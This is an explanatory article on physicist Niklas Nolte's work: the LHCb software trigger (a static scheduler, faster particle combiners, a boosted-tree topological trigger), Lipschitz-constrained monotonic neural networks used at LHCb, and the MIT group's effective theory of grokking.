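# Niklas Nolte: from particle physics at LHCb to machine learning research

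## Who is Niklas Nolte, and what did he build for the LHCb experiment?

Niklas Nolte is a physicist who moved from particle physics into machine learning. He took his doctorate at TU Dortmund University in Germany and did much of the work at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. He submitted his thesis, *A Selection Framework for LHCb's Upgrade Trigger* (2020), on 17 December 2020. His supervisor Johannes Albrecht and Johannes Erdmann examined it. He was a postdoctoral researcher in Mike Williams's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 2021 to 2023 and then went to Meta, according to Williams's *Dark Sectors+Real-Time Processing @ LHCb & AI for Scientific Discovery* (2024). He continued to work on the subject of his thesis at MIT, at least for a while, and in April 2022 he gave a talk on it to the American Physical Society, *Streamlining LHCb's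 Upgrade Trigger System* (2022). At Meta he has researched language models.

### The detector and its trigger

LHCb is one of four large detectors on the Large Hadron Collider, the 26.7-kilometre ring in which CERN collides protons. It specialises in particles that contain a beauty or a charm quark, heavier relatives of the quarks in ordinary matter. Physicists measure how these particles decay and compare the results with the Standard Model, the current theory of elementary particles. One aim is to find differences between matter and antimatter that the theory does not predict, because the ones it does predict are too small to explain why the universe has so much more matter than antimatter. Halving the statistical uncertainty of such a measurement takes four times as many decays, so LHCb needs a great many of them. An upgrade between 2018 and 2022 prepared the detector for five times its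 former luminosity (roughly, the rate of collisions).

Bunches of protons cross inside the detector up to 40 million times a second, and about 30 million of those crossings produce a collision that LHCb has to examine. Physicists call the record of one crossing an event. After the upgrade, an event contains about five proton-proton collisions on average. The detector puts out some 4 terabytes a second, of which about 10 gigabytes a second can go to permanent storage. A system called the trigger selects which data to keep while the collider runs and permanently discards the rest.

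Until 2018, the first stage of the trigger was electronics that selected events with simple signs, such as a large energy deposit, and passed one million of them a second to the software. With a fivefold rise in luminosity, keeping the output at one million would require higher thresholds, which would remove the additional signal along with the additional background. Evans, Fitzpatrick and Horswill (2025), in *An Automated Bandwidth Division for the LHCb Upgrade Trigger*, describe this as saturation and identify decays into hadrons (particles made up of quarks) as the ones affected. LHCb therefore removed the hardware stage and became the first detector at a hadron collider with a trigger entirely in software.

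The software now had to handle thirty times as many events, and each event was more crowded. Nolte estimates that together these changes increased the computing required about a hundredfold. The budget was also tight. In its 2014 plan, LHCb allotted 2.8 million Swiss francs for the computers and assumed that the computing power a franc buys would grow by 37% a year. In 2017 the collaboration lowered that rate to 10%, which reduced the expected growth over ten years from a factor of 23 to a factor of 2.6. On the revised figures, the first software stage was six times too slow.

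That first stage, HLT1, reconstructs part of each event and reduces 30 million events a second to about one million. The remaining events stay on disk while the detector's calibration is updated. The second stage, HLT2, then fully reconstructs them and makes the final selection. The collider delivers collisions only about half the time, so HLT2, unlike HLT1, can catch up during the pauses.

Williams gives the number of first-stage machines as 170. If they share thirty million events a second, each handles about 176,000 a second, or one every 6 microseconds or slightly less. This is an average rate, not the time any one event takes, because the machines use graphics processors (GPUs), which each work on many events at once. Scarabotto (2026), in *The first-level full-software GPU-optimised trigger at LHCb*, counts 164 servers with three GPUs each. The GPU software is a separate project, Allen,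 which Nolte leaves aside in the thesis. His three contributions were written for ordinary processors and matter mostly for HLT2.

### A scheduler that settles the order in advance

A trigger program consists of many small algorithms. One finds tracks, another picks out muons (heavier relatives of the electron), and another joins two tracks at a common point. HLT2 needs thousands of selections and tens of thousands of algorithm instances (Matev, Nolte and Pearce, 2020, *Configuration and scheduling of the LHCb trigger application*). The scheduler determines which algorithms run and when, and must respect both the data flow (an algorithm cannot start before its input exists) and the control flow (a selection that has already failed should not continue).

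LHCb's software framework already had a multi-core scheduler named Avalanche. It worked out the next step while an event was being processed, and ran algorithms from the same event in parallel where it could. Scheduling about 250 tasks this way took at least 2.5 milliseconds per event. Nolte compares that with a rough budget of one millisecond of processor time for all the work on an event, based on 1,000 machines with 30 cores each handling 30 million events a second. HLT2 has about thirty times as long, but scheduling 1,000 tasks would still take a third of it.

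The solution was to stop processing parts of the same event in parallel. Events are independent of one another, so each thread (a sequence of instructions that one processor core can run) can process a whole event by itself. The order of the algorithms then no longer depends on what other threads are doing, so the program can set it once, before any data arrive.

The program matches every algorithm's declared inputs to the outputs of others to list what each decision step depends on. It then goes through the decision steps repeatedly, moving a step to the ordered list as soon as all its predecessors are there. If a full pass moves nothing, the dependencies are circular and the program stops with an error.

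During the run, every event has its own small table with the state of each step. The thread goes through the fixed list and checks whether any undecided selection still needs each step. For example, a selection for a beauty particle that decays into two muons first looks for suitable muons, then tries to join them at a common point. If the first step finds none, the selection is decided and the thread skips the second step unless another selection needs it. No algorithm runs twice on one event. When LHCb introduced the scheduler, it immediately revealed that the existing reconstruction was producing data that no other algorithm used.

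In the simplest test, which ran the real HLT1 chain of about 15 algorithms, Nolte found no difference in speed between his scheduler and a bare one with almost no logic. The harder tests used dummy algorithms that only kept the processor busy for a set time. Scheduling took under 0.5% of processor time with 10 selections of five steps each, at 30,000 events a second on one machine, and under 2% with 500 selections of ten steps, at about 1,000 events a second. In the 500-selection test, other parts of the framework slowed the program down much more than scheduling did. Nolte writes that only the complete HLT2 would be a real test.

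Four people worked out the general ideas for the scheduler, and Nolte supplied the lower-level ideas, the details and the implementation. *A new scheduling algorithm for the LHCb upgrade trigger application* (Govorkova, Hasse and colleagues, 2020) describes the work and has seven authors, including Nolte. By December 2020 the scheduler was the standard one for the upgrade software on ordinary processors, and the Allen developers were adapting a version of it for GPUs.

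### Faster filtering and combination of particles

Once HLT2 has reconstructed the tracks, most of the remaining work is filtering and combining. To find a beauty particle that decayed into a pion and a kaon (two common light particles), the program first keeps the pions and kaons that have enough momentum and do not point back to the original collision. It then pairs each pion with each kaon, drops the pairs whose tracks do not pass close to each other, and fits a common origin for each remaining pair. The number of combinations grows steeply with the number of particles combined. With a hundred candidates for each particle, there are ten thousand pairs or a million triples. Nolte measured the older HLT2 program on simulated upgrade events and found that filters and combiners took about 23% of its running time.

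He rebuilt this part with Olli Lupton. In the older system, LoKi, a physicist wrote a criterion as a line of text, and the program assembled it from ready-made pieces at start-up. This was convenient, but every piece added an indirect call each time the criterion ran. The replacement, ThOr (for "throughput oriented"), keeps the text interface but translates the criteria into machine code when the software is built.

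The time to run a typical filter for displaced tracks fell from 171 to 12.8 microseconds. This somewhat overstates the gain from the new framework, because about 60% of the 171 microseconds was spent computing one quantity with a general method, which the new code replaced with a specialised one. The framework's own effect is clearer in a bare check for muons, which involves almost no physics and went from 11.6 to 4.6 microseconds.

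The other change was to the layout of particles in memory. LHCb had stored each particle's identity, momentum, track and other properties side by side, followed by those of the next particle. Reading only the momenta was slow because processors fetch memory in fixed-size chunks, and most of each chunk went unused. The new design stores each property in its own array, so all the momenta are next to each other. This layout also suits the vector instructions in modern processors, which apply one operation to four or eight adjacent numbers at once.

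Nolte compared the combiners on one decay, that of a charm particle (the $D^+$) into a kaon and two pions:

| Combiner | Memory layout | Time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Older general combiner | one record per particle | 256 |
| Older combiner with early rejection of pairs | one record per particle | 77.1 |
| New combiner with ThOr | one record per particle | 38.8 |
| New combiner with ThOr, one number at a time | one array per property | 10.2 |
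| The same, four numbers at a time | one array per property | 7.5 |
| The same, eight numbers at a time | one array per property | 6.9 |

The total reduction from top to bottom is a factor of 37, but the first drop doesn't come from the new work. It comes from another existing program that, unlike the older general combiner, could reject a bad pair before adding the third particle. The new work is an elevenfold improvement over that existing program.

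Vector instructions removed only about a third of the last 10.2 microseconds, because there were often too few combinations to fill them. The new code saved more time by no longer requesting fresh memory each time it checks that two particles in a combination do not share a track. But the array layout slowed the muon filter from 4.6 back to 10.4 microseconds, because the filter now copies the surviving particles into new arrays.

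All these timings come from 10,000 simulated events on a single core. In 2020 the array-based combiner could not yet handle neutral particles, or particles that were themselves combinations. According to Scarabotto, the running HLT2 still uses both the ThOr selections and the array layout. It has about 3,000 selections and must process at least 500,000 events a second, and it now reaches 900,000. It is unclear how much of that speed comes from these two changes. Nolte had estimated that the reconstruction, a separate part of the program, also needed to become about twice as fast.

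### The topological trigger

Storage was a constraint as well as speed, so the thesis turns to the topological trigger, the HLT2 selection that uses the most storage. LHCb had set aside 3 of the 10 gigabytes a second for it.

Beauty particles typically fly millimetres to centimetres before they decay, so their decay products start from a point visibly away from the collision. Most HLT2 selections look for one particular decay, but the topological trigger uses only this geometry and the particles' motion. It therefore covers hundreds of decays, including ones for which nobody has written a selection. It combines two or three displaced tracks that pass within a millimetre of each other and have enough momentum perpendicular to the beam. Far too many combinations meet these loose requirements, so a classifier filters them further.

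A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, here signal and background. Nolte trained his on examples labeled with the correct class. These training data had to be simulated, because what really decayed is known only in a simulation. For signal he used ten kinds of beauty decay, with roughly 90,000 to 280,000 events each, and for background a simulation of ordinary collisions.

The classifier itself was a large set of decision trees. A decision tree asks a short series of yes-or-no questions (is this a muon? is its momentum across the beam above a certain value?) and ends in a number. One tree is crude. Boosting adds trees one after another and fits each to the errors that the others have left:

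$$F_k(x) = F_{k-1}(x) + \gamma_k h_k(x)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $F_{k-1}$ is the sum of the trees so far, $h_k$ is the new tree, and $\gamma_k$ is a weight that minimizes the total error. A neural network, the other common kind of classifier, instead passes the input through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, and training adjusts the weights.

LHCb had used boosted trees for the topological trigger before. Nolte replaced an older boosting program that used 100 trees with a newer one that used up to 3,000. A classifier with so many trees can overfit, meaning it learns accidents of its training examples and does worse on new ones. To guard against this, Nolte divided the data into three parts, trained on two and tested on the one held out, and did this three times. He also stopped adding trees once the held-out results no longer improved.

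Nolte compared the old and new classifiers by the probability that each ranks a random signal example above a random background example, so a score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On simulated decays into three pions, the score rose from 0.846 to 0.929, and on two other decays it rose by about 0.02. On the remaining two it fell slightly, in the worse case from 0.970 to 0.960. Nolte concludes that the new classifier is better in general, which seems fair. He suspects that overfitting explains some of the differences between decays. One of the two decays on which the old classifier did better had about three times as many examples as any other.

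The remaining option was to shrink each stored event. LHCb normally saved the whole of any event that passed the topological trigger, about 90 kilobytes, of which 55 described the "long" tracks that cross the entire detector. Most of those tracks come from other collisions in the same crossing and are useless for studying the beauty decay. A selection for one known decay can save just that decay's particles, but the topological trigger has often found only two or three tracks of a longer chain, which makes it hard to tell which other tracks to keep.

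Nolte built on an earlier study by Alex Pearce and Vladislav Belavin. He first tried a simple rule that kept only displaced tracks and those pointing back to the same collision as the candidate, but it lost too much. He then trained a second boosted-tree classifier on pairs of a candidate and a track, with inputs such as how closely the two approach each other. This classifier could discard half of the long tracks, and for every simulated decay, fewer than 5% of events lost a track from a beauty particle. Given the sizes above, discarding half of the long tracks shrinks an event by about 30%.

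LHCb could use the saved space for other selections or for a looser topological trigger. The table shows what the looser trigger would gain. Each value in the last two columns is Nolte's figure for the loose requirements multiplied by his figure for the classifier, and applies to simulated events that have already passed HLT1.

| Decay | Pass the loose requirements | Selected overall, whole event stored | Selected overall, half the long tracks stored |
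|---|---|---|---|
| $B^0 \to K^+\pi^-$ | 35.9% | 33.1% | 33.5% |
| $B_s^0 \to \phi\phi$ | 73.7% | 55.7% | 58.9% |
| $B^0 \to D^+D^-$ | 79.1% | 28.0% | 33.9% |
| $B^0 \to D^{*-}\tau^+\nu$, with the tau decaying to three pions | 46.6% | 12.2% | 16.9% |

The decays that are hardest for the trigger to select gain the most. Nolte acknowledges the risk that a mistake cannot be repaired if the information needed to fix it was not stored. In 2016 a software error in a momentum correction spoiled some of LHCb's electron data, and physicists could have corrected it if they had kept the full events.

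Partial storage is now routine at LHCb. According to Scarabotto, about 70% of selections save only what belongs to the signal candidate, and others save the candidate with some additional objects. Scarabotto does not discuss the topological trigger, so it is unclear whether Nolte's track classifier went into use. The boosted trees were probably not used for long. Williams reported in 2024 that LHCb had adopted a neural network design from the MIT group, one with guaranteed behaviour, for "all major classification tasks", which presumably include the topological trigger.

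## How did he help build neural networks with guaranteed behaviour?

At MIT, Nolte worked with Mike Williams and Williams's doctoral student Ouail Kitouni on a new classifier for the LHCb trigger. They wanted some of its properties to hold for every possible input, regardless of the training data. *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* (Kitouni, Nolte and Williams, 2021) presented the design, and *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (Nolte, Kitouni and Williams, 2023) added tests outside physics. Nolte's entry in the computer science bibliography dblp (*Niklas Nolte*) lists Kitouni first for the preprint of the 2023 paper and Nolte first for the conference version. A footnote in the conference version states that the two contributed equally. As of September 2025, the entry lists nine works that Nolte and Kitouni wrote together, starting with the 2021 paper, and Williams co-wrote six of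 them.

### The problem in the trigger

LHCb cannot recover an event that the trigger has discarded, so a classifier's mistakes are permanent. Some mistakes come from small errors in the inputs. The classifier is trained on simulations, which never match the detector exactly, and the detector's calibration drifts during data-taking. If the classifier's score changes steeply with an input, a slight shift in that input can push good events below the threshold.

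Other mistakes involve unusual particles. Large displacement and high momentum across the beam are typical of beauty and charm decays, so more of either should count in a candidate's favour. But in the training data, the most extreme values mostly belong to background. Some of this background arises when particles from the collision hit detector material and create new particles far from the collision point. The software also sometimes reconstructs tracks that don't exist. These can appear to have very high momentum because a straight line, the simplest path through the detector, corresponds to the highest momentum.

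An ordinary network learns to reject the most displaced candidates because this maximises the number of correct decisions on the training data, where few beauty or charm particles live longer than about 10 picoseconds. However, the longest-lived ones are especially valuable for some measurements. Several proposed explanations of dark matter also predict undiscovered particles that live longer still, and the training data cannot include all of them.

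### How the guarantee works

Kitouni and colleagues start with a network $g$ whose output cannot change faster than a chosen limit, the Lipschitz constant $\lambda$. For any two inputs $x$ and $y$,

$$|g(x)-g(y)| \le \lambda \sum_i |x_i-y_i|$$

If $\lambda$ is 2 and a calibration error shifts one input by 0.01, the score moves by at most 0.02. The condition also means that the slope of $g$ in each input lies between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$. The next step is to add $\lambda$ times every input in which the score should never fall:

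$$f(x) = g(x) + \lambda \sum_{i \in I} x_i$$

Here $I$ is the set of those inputs. The slope of the complete network $f$ in any of them is

$$\lambda + (\text{slope of } g) \ge \lambda - \lambda = 0$$

Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and training has given $g$ a slope of −0.7 in the displacement. The total slope is then 0.3, so the score still rises with displacement, but slowly. The slope of $g$ can range from −1 to 1, so the total can range from 0 to 2. Training can therefore change how strongly an input affects the score but cannot reverse the direction of that effect, even far outside the range of the training data.

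The guarantee applies when one input rises and the others stay fixed. Kitouni and colleagues warn against requiring the score to rise with each of two inputs that always move in opposite directions, because that requirement makes no sense.

The formula above measures distance by adding up the changes in the individual inputs (the 1-norm), which limits each slope separately. Ordinary straight-line distance would limit the combined slope instead, so $f$ could not ignore two monotonic inputs at once. With $\lambda = 1$, $g$ would need a slope of −1 in both, for a combined slope of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, which is over the limit of 1.

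Other ways to make networks monotonic already existed. One was to give all weights the same sign, which severely restricts what a network can represent. Another was to penalise negative slopes during training, check whether the finished network was monotonic, and train again with a stronger penalty if it wasn't.

### Keeping the network within its limit

It remains to build a $g$ that respects $\lambda$. A network with $m$ layers computes

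$$g(x) = W^m\sigma(W^{m-1}\sigma(\dots\sigma(W^1x+b^1)\dots)+b^{m-1})+b^m$$

where the $W$s are matrices of weights, the $b$s are constants, and $\sigma$ is the activation function, a simple nonlinear step between layers. Each column of a matrix holds the weights that lead out of one node. If that node's value changes by 1, the values in the next layer change in total by no more than the sum of the column's absolute weights. The largest column sum is the matrix's norm, $\|W\|_1$. Changes multiply from layer to layer, so $g$ stays within its limit if

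$$\prod_{i=1}^{m} \|W^i\|_1 \le \lambda$$

and the activation function does not amplify anything. Each layer gets an equal share of the limit, $\lambda^{1/m}$. For three layers and $\lambda = 2$, the share is about 1.26.

There are two main ways to enforce this. For a matrix with two columns whose sums are 2.52 and 0.5, the simpler method divides the whole matrix by 2, which brings the sums to 1.26 and 0.25. The other method, which was new, shrinks only the columns that exceed the limit, so the sums become 1.26 and 0.5. It gave somewhat better training results, but it does not work for convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. Either way, the normalisation happens during training, and the finished program uses the normalised weights.

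The activation function determines how much the network can still represent. A common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so its slope there is zero, and later layers cannot restore the lost slope because their weights are limited too. With $\lambda = 1$, a ReLU network cannot represent the absolute value $|x|$. This is a problem for a monotonic network because $f$ can ignore an input only if $g$ reaches a slope of exactly $-\lambda$ in that input.

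Kitouni and colleagues therefore used GroupSort, which Cem Anil, James Lucas and Roger Grosse had proposed in 2019. It sorts the values in a layer, either all together or in groups. Sorting reorders the values without shrinking them, but it is nonlinear because the new order depends on the input. For instance, a network can obtain $|x|$ by computing $x/2$ and $-x/2$, sorting them, and subtracting the smaller from the larger. All the weights in this calculation stay within the limit of 1.

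### Tests on LHCb data and public datasets

The LHCb test used pairs of tracks from simulated collisions, as in HLT1. The network had three layers of 20 nodes, a $\lambda$ of 2, and four inputs: the tracks' summed momentum perpendicular to the beam, how clearly they miss the collision point, how well they meet at a common point, and how far that point is from the collision. Kitouni and colleagues compared it with an unconstrained network of the same size and with 1,000 boosted trees that were also monotonic.

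In a simplified version with only the first two inputs, the unconstrained network selected fewer particles as their lifetime increased. Both monotonic classifiers had a nearly constant efficiency above a few picoseconds, though their efficiency averaged over all lifetimes was a few percent lower. The trees had a jagged boundary between signal and background, where the efficiency can jump, and this complicates measurements of momentum distributions. The new network had a smooth boundary and ran four times faster in the GPU trigger than the boosted trees that LHCb had planned to use.

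Nolte and colleagues then tested their networks on six public datasets, each with some inputs whose direction of influence is known in advance. A credit model, for example, should not rate an applicant as riskier for having a higher income. The table compares their networks with the best earlier monotonic method, with the number of adjustable parameters in brackets where the paper gives it.

| Task | Measure | Earlier method | New network |
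|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending within two years (COMPAS) | accuracy | 68.8% (23,112) | 69.3% (37) |
| Comments on a blog post | error | 0.158 (8,492) | 0.160 (2,225) |
| The same, fewer inputs | error | – | 0.155 (177) |
| Loan default | accuracy | 65.2% (8,502) | 65.4% (753) |
| The same, fewer inputs | accuracy | – | 65.3% (69) |
| Disease in chest X-rays, image network fixed | accuracy | 62.3% (12,792) | 67.6% (1,043) |
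| The same, image network also trained | accuracy | 66.3% (12,792) | 70.0% (1,043) |
| Heart disease | accuracy | 86% | 89.6% |
| Fuel economy of cars | squared error | 8.81 | 7.58 |

The gain in accuracy is clear only for the X-rays. For heart disease and cars, the difference is within the stated uncertainties, and the car dataset has just 398 examples. The scores for the earlier methods come from their own papers, not from new runs. The reduction in size is more striking, and it matters for a trigger, which has very little time and memory for each event.

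In *Finding NEEMo*, Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2022) also used networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 to study jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. Physicists can measure the distance between two patterns of particles as the least work needed to rearrange the energy of one into the other. A theorem turns this into a search over all functions with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 for the one that differs most between the patterns. NEEMo trains a network to find that function while adjusting a geometric shape to reduce the distance. In synthetic tests it fitted circles, a triangle and an ellipse, and it could determine whether a jet had three, four or five clusters. The method is slow, and whether it could ever run during data-taking is an open question.

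### How restrictive is the constraint?

In principle, a Lipschitz limit need not reduce a classifier's accuracy. If the classifier decides by the sign of its output, dividing all its outputs by 100 makes its slopes a hundred times smaller without changing any decision. During training, however, standard objectives reward large, confident outputs, and a limited network may end up with larger outputs but fewer correct decisions. Kitouni and colleagues demonstrated this on two interlocking crescents of points and reduced the problem by rescaling the output inside the objective. They found no sign of it in problems like LHCb's, with few inputs and overlapping classes. With the rescaled objective, Nolte and colleagues also got networks to memorise standard image collections completely, even with random labels. This shows that the networks can represent complicated functions, but not that they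 generalise well.

The two papers list other limitations. The usual random starting weights do not suit normalised networks, and batch normalisation, a standard training aid, can break the guarantee. There is also no proof that the papers' normalisation method allows every function within the limit. Anil and colleagues proved this for a closely related method, which limits the weights entering a node instead of those leaving it.

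The product of the matrix norms may also greatly overstate how steep a network is, leaving it with less freedom than $\lambda$ suggests. In *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) give an example with two ReLU steps, the first multiplying its input by 1,000 and the second by −1,000. The product is a million, yet the output is always zero. Earlier studies of networks trained without a constraint had found overestimates from a factor of 100 to more than $10^{20}$. Kuang and colleagues argue that the gap can close when training penalises the product, because a network with spare parameters can often lower the product and still compute nearly the same function.

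Their experiments suggest that sorting does not make full use of the limit. They trained networks with a constant of 1 to compress and reconstruct images of handwritten digits. Networks with sorting activations did no better than principal component analysis, a linear method, while a network with an activation built from sines and cosines had 12–24% less error. ReLU with the same training procedure did not beat the linear method either, so the activation function probably made the difference. These networks used straight-line distance and had hundreds of inputs, so the result may not apply to LHCb's small classifiers.

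### Use at LHCb

LHCb was already using the new network to collect data in 2022. The network selects pairs of tracks in HLT1, and Evans and colleagues report that this selection and a simpler one for single tracks account for most of HLT1's output. General selections of this kind keep 65–95% of beauty decays at the normal output rate, but that range does not show how much the network contributes.

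The topological trigger in HLT2 followed. Early in 2022, an abstract that Nolte co-wrote in the German Physical Society's programme *DAQ and Trigger 2* (DPG, 2022) still treated boosted trees as the baseline and the network as "a more experimental technique". A year later, Schulte, Delaney and colleagues (2023), in *Development of the Topological Trigger for LHCb Run 3*, described a version with two networks, one for two-track candidates and one for three-track candidates. They chose Lipschitz constants of 1.75 and 2.0, small enough that errors within the detector's resolution would not change the score much. On a simulated decay that was not in the training data, the trigger kept about 80% of candidates with high momentum perpendicular to the beam, even at half the planned output rate.

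*Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system*, by Delaney, Schulte and colleagues including Nolte, who was by then at Meta, describes the networks in more detail. Each has four hidden layers of 16, 32, 64 and 32 nodes. The two-track network must be monotonic in four of its nine inputs, and the three-track network in seven of its 17. The two-track network selected more of the highly displaced candidates than an unconstrained network of the same size, and about as many of the rest. Its efficiency still dropped at the largest displacements, because the other inputs can look more like background there.

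Williams said in 2024 that LHCb had adopted the design for all major classification tasks, and other reports are consistent with this. Poluektov (2025), in *Machine learning in LHCb's real-time processing*, lists the topological trigger and the identification of muons and electrons in HLT1 as uses of the design. *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025) rates the topological networks above the boosted trees used before the upgrade. The networks need maintenance. LHCb retrained them for the conditions expected in 2024 and chose new Lipschitz constants, according to CERN's *Topological Trigger Update 2024 April* (2024).

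Busier events have since revealed a limit to the guarantee. Albrecht, Bertolin and colleagues (2026), in *Decorrelation of neural networks from particle lifetimes*, explain that the software sometimes combines tracks from different collisions into a candidate with a falsely long lifetime. Such background dominates at long lifetimes, so the networks learn to give long-lived candidates lower scores. Monotonicity does not prevent this because the networks receive quantities related to lifetime, but not lifetime itself. In one simulated decay, the two-track efficiency fell by about 2.5 percentage points per picosecond beyond 4 picoseconds. Adding a training penalty, based on a method that Kitouni, Williams and two others published in 2021, reduced the fall to 1.1 points per picosecond.

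The most direct test of robustness comes from the muon and electron networks, which use the Lipschitz limit and have only about 500 parameters each. In *Real-time lepton identification at LHCb in Run 3 using Lipschitz neural networks*, Casais Vidal, Richardson and colleagues (2026) compared them with otherwise identical networks that were effectively unconstrained. The two kinds performed identically under normal simulated conditions, and small distortions of the detector barely affected either. When the researchers shifted two muon stations by 20 millimetres in opposite directions, the constrained network kept 83% of muons and the unconstrained one kept 75%. When they spread electron signals 30% wider, the figures were 81% and 76%.

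LHCb does not expect muon stations to move that far, so the limit mainly protects against serious faults. The networks also improve on the simpler criteria they replaced. Below 6 GeV, the electron network keeps 69% of electrons, compared with 12% before. These efficiencies also come from simulation. For real data-taking, Casais Vidal and colleagues report only that LHCb has validated the networks and that they have been running stably.

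## How did he and his colleagues explain what neural networks learn?

While designing networks with guaranteed behaviour, Nolte, Kitouni and Williams also studied what ordinary networks learn and when. They began with arithmetic, where the right answer is always known, and then moved to atomic nuclei.

### Grokking

In January 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues described how small networks learned arithmetic tables with some of the entries missing. The networks soon memorised every entry they were shown but got the missing ones wrong. Much later, when there seemed to be nothing left to learn, they began to fill in the missing entries correctly. Power and colleagues called this grokking.

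In *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022), Ziming Liu, Kitouni, Nolte, Eric Michaud, Max Tegmark and Williams, all at MIT, proposed an explanation. It is the only paper with Liu and Tegmark in Nolte's dblp entry. The group wanted to know how such a network generalises at all, why it takes longer with fewer training examples, and what causes the delay.

They worked mostly with a toy model that adds two whole numbers between 0 and $p-1$. The network receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols, so nothing tells it that 6 comes after 5. It represents each symbol by an embedding, a list of numbers that starts out random and changes during training. It adds the two embeddings and passes the result to a decoder, a small network that produces the answer:

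$$(a,b) \mapsto \mathrm{Dec}(E_a + E_b)$$

Suppose the training data include 6 + 8 = 14 but not 5 + 9. If training has moved the embeddings so that $E_5 + E_9 = E_6 + E_8$, the decoder receives the same input for both sums and outputs 14 for both. The four embeddings are then the corners of a parallelogram.

Training creates parallelograms because different pairs can have the same sum. The decoder must give the same answer to 0 + 2 and 1 + 1, for example. If it never gives the same output for two different inputs, which the theory assumes, the embedding sums have to coincide. Each coincidence is an equation, and the equations can be combined. A network trained on 0 + 2, 1 + 1, 1 + 3 and 2 + 2 must satisfy

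$$E_0 + E_2 = 2E_1, \qquad E_1 + E_3 = 2E_2$$

Adding the two equations gives $E_0 + E_3 = E_1 + E_2$, so if the network has also been trained on 1 + 2, it can solve 0 + 3. With enough training pairs, the only kind of arrangement left has all the embeddings evenly spaced along a straight line.

Liu and colleagues measured progress towards this arrangement with a representation quality index:

$$\mathrm{RQI} = \frac{\text{parallelograms present in the embeddings}}{\text{parallelograms possible in the full addition table}}$$

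The index is 1 for the evenly spaced line and almost always 0 for random embeddings. They also predicted each network's accuracy from its embeddings alone, and the predictions closely matched the measured accuracy.

### An effective theory of the embeddings

To predict how long the line takes to form, Liu and colleagues borrowed a method from physics. An effective theory keeps only the quantities that matter for the behaviour in question, and theirs keeps only the embeddings. They replaced the real training objective with an effective loss, which measures how far the embeddings are from forming the parallelograms that the training data imply:

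$$\ell_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{Z_0\,|P|}\sum_{(i,j,m,n)\in P} |E_i+E_j-E_m-E_n|^2, \qquad Z_0=\sum_k |E_k|^2$$

Here $P$ is the set of those parallelograms, $|P|$ is their number, and the embeddings are shifted and rescaled to a standard position and size. As training reduces this loss, the deviations from the final arrangement break up into independent patterns, each of which shrinks as $e^{-\lambda_i t}$. Two of the rates are always zero, because shifting or stretching the whole line leaves every equation satisfied. The third, $\lambda_3$, belongs to the slowest remaining pattern and therefore sets the time to generalise:

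$$t \sim \frac{1}{\lambda_3}, \qquad \text{or about } \frac{1}{\lambda_3\eta} \text{ training steps}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Liu and colleagues called $\lambda_3$ the grokking rate.

With too few training examples, $\lambda_3$ is also zero. The embeddings can then satisfy every equation without lying on a line, and nothing drives the network to generalise. Above the threshold, more examples tend to raise $\lambda_3$ and make the network generalise sooner. For $p = 10$ there are 55 different sums, and the theory puts the threshold at about 40% of them, or 22. In real training runs, the number of steps needed to form nearly all the parallelograms also changed sharply at about 40%.

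The theory does best at predicting the threshold. It also correctly predicts that more data leads to faster generalisation, but its predicted numbers of steps are off. Liu and colleagues suggest this may be because the theory leaves out the decoder, assuming that it barely changes while the embeddings move. The theory also measures straight-line distance between embedding sums, whereas a real decoder may give the same answer across a whole region, so the sums need not coincide exactly.

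### Four phases of learning

Without a decoder, the theory cannot say when a network memorises its training examples, so it cannot explain the delay between memorising and generalising. Liu and colleagues studied that by experiment. They varied how fast the embeddings and the decoder learned, and the decoder's weight decay, a constant pull of its weights towards zero that keeps it simple. They sorted the results into four phases:

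| Phase | Over 90% correct on training examples within 100,000 steps | Over 90% correct on unseen examples within 100,000 steps | Delay between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | yes | yes | under 1,000 steps |
| Grokking | yes | yes | 1,000 steps or more |
| Memorization | yes | no | – |
| Confusion | no | no | – |

When the decoder learned quickly and the embeddings slowly, the network memorized the training examples before the embeddings had any useful structure. The best results came when the embeddings learned faster than the decoder, but not too much faster. When the decoder was fast but weight decay kept it very simple, the network could not fit the training examples. Grokking occurred at settings between those that produced comprehension and those that produced memorization, and Liu and colleagues took this as a sign that it results from badly chosen training settings.

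They then trained a transformer, the network design behind current language models, on addition modulo 53, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that 52 + 2 = 1. A two-dimensional projection of its embeddings showed no pattern while the transformer was only memorising, but showed a circle when it generalised. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the decoder during training, brought the time to generalise below 1,000 steps and removed the delay. Some weight decay in the decoder also helped, unlike in the toy model.

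The evidence for the transformer is less direct. A projection can miss structure, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to show that a network generalises only when structure exists. They also produced grokking in a network that recognises handwritten digits, the first case on a mainstream benchmark.

### How the explanation has held up

Grokking can also occur in linear regression, which has no embeddings to arrange. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) showed this in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* with a rather contrived example that had two training points, three misleading inputs, and starting weights set heavily against the useful input. They also found grokking in Gaussian processes, which predict from the similarity between examples and needed no such special starting point. In both cases, grokking disappeared when they removed the penalty on complexity. They suggest that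 it can occur in any model whose training balances error against complexity.

The parallelograms therefore can't explain grokking in general, but they may still explain why networks generalise in arithmetic. Miller and colleagues themselves considered explanations based on learned representations the most popular kind, and thought there was decent evidence for them.

Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved in *To Grok Grokking* that grokking occurs in ridge regression, a linear method with a penalty on large weights, and noted that earlier explanations lacked a complete proof. In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) argue that weight decay leaves a small error after the network has memorised its examples, and that this error keeps reshaping what the network has learned. They predict that the time to generalise is inversely proportional to the learning rate multiplied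 by the weight decay, whereas the 2022 formula includes the learning rate but not weight decay. Their prediction held in a grid of 7,560 small networks and another of 1,890 transformers.

However, Pracher and colleagues note that linear models with fixed features follow the same rule. Timing alone therefore can't show that a network is learning new features, so the rough match on timing is also weaker evidence for the 2022 theory.

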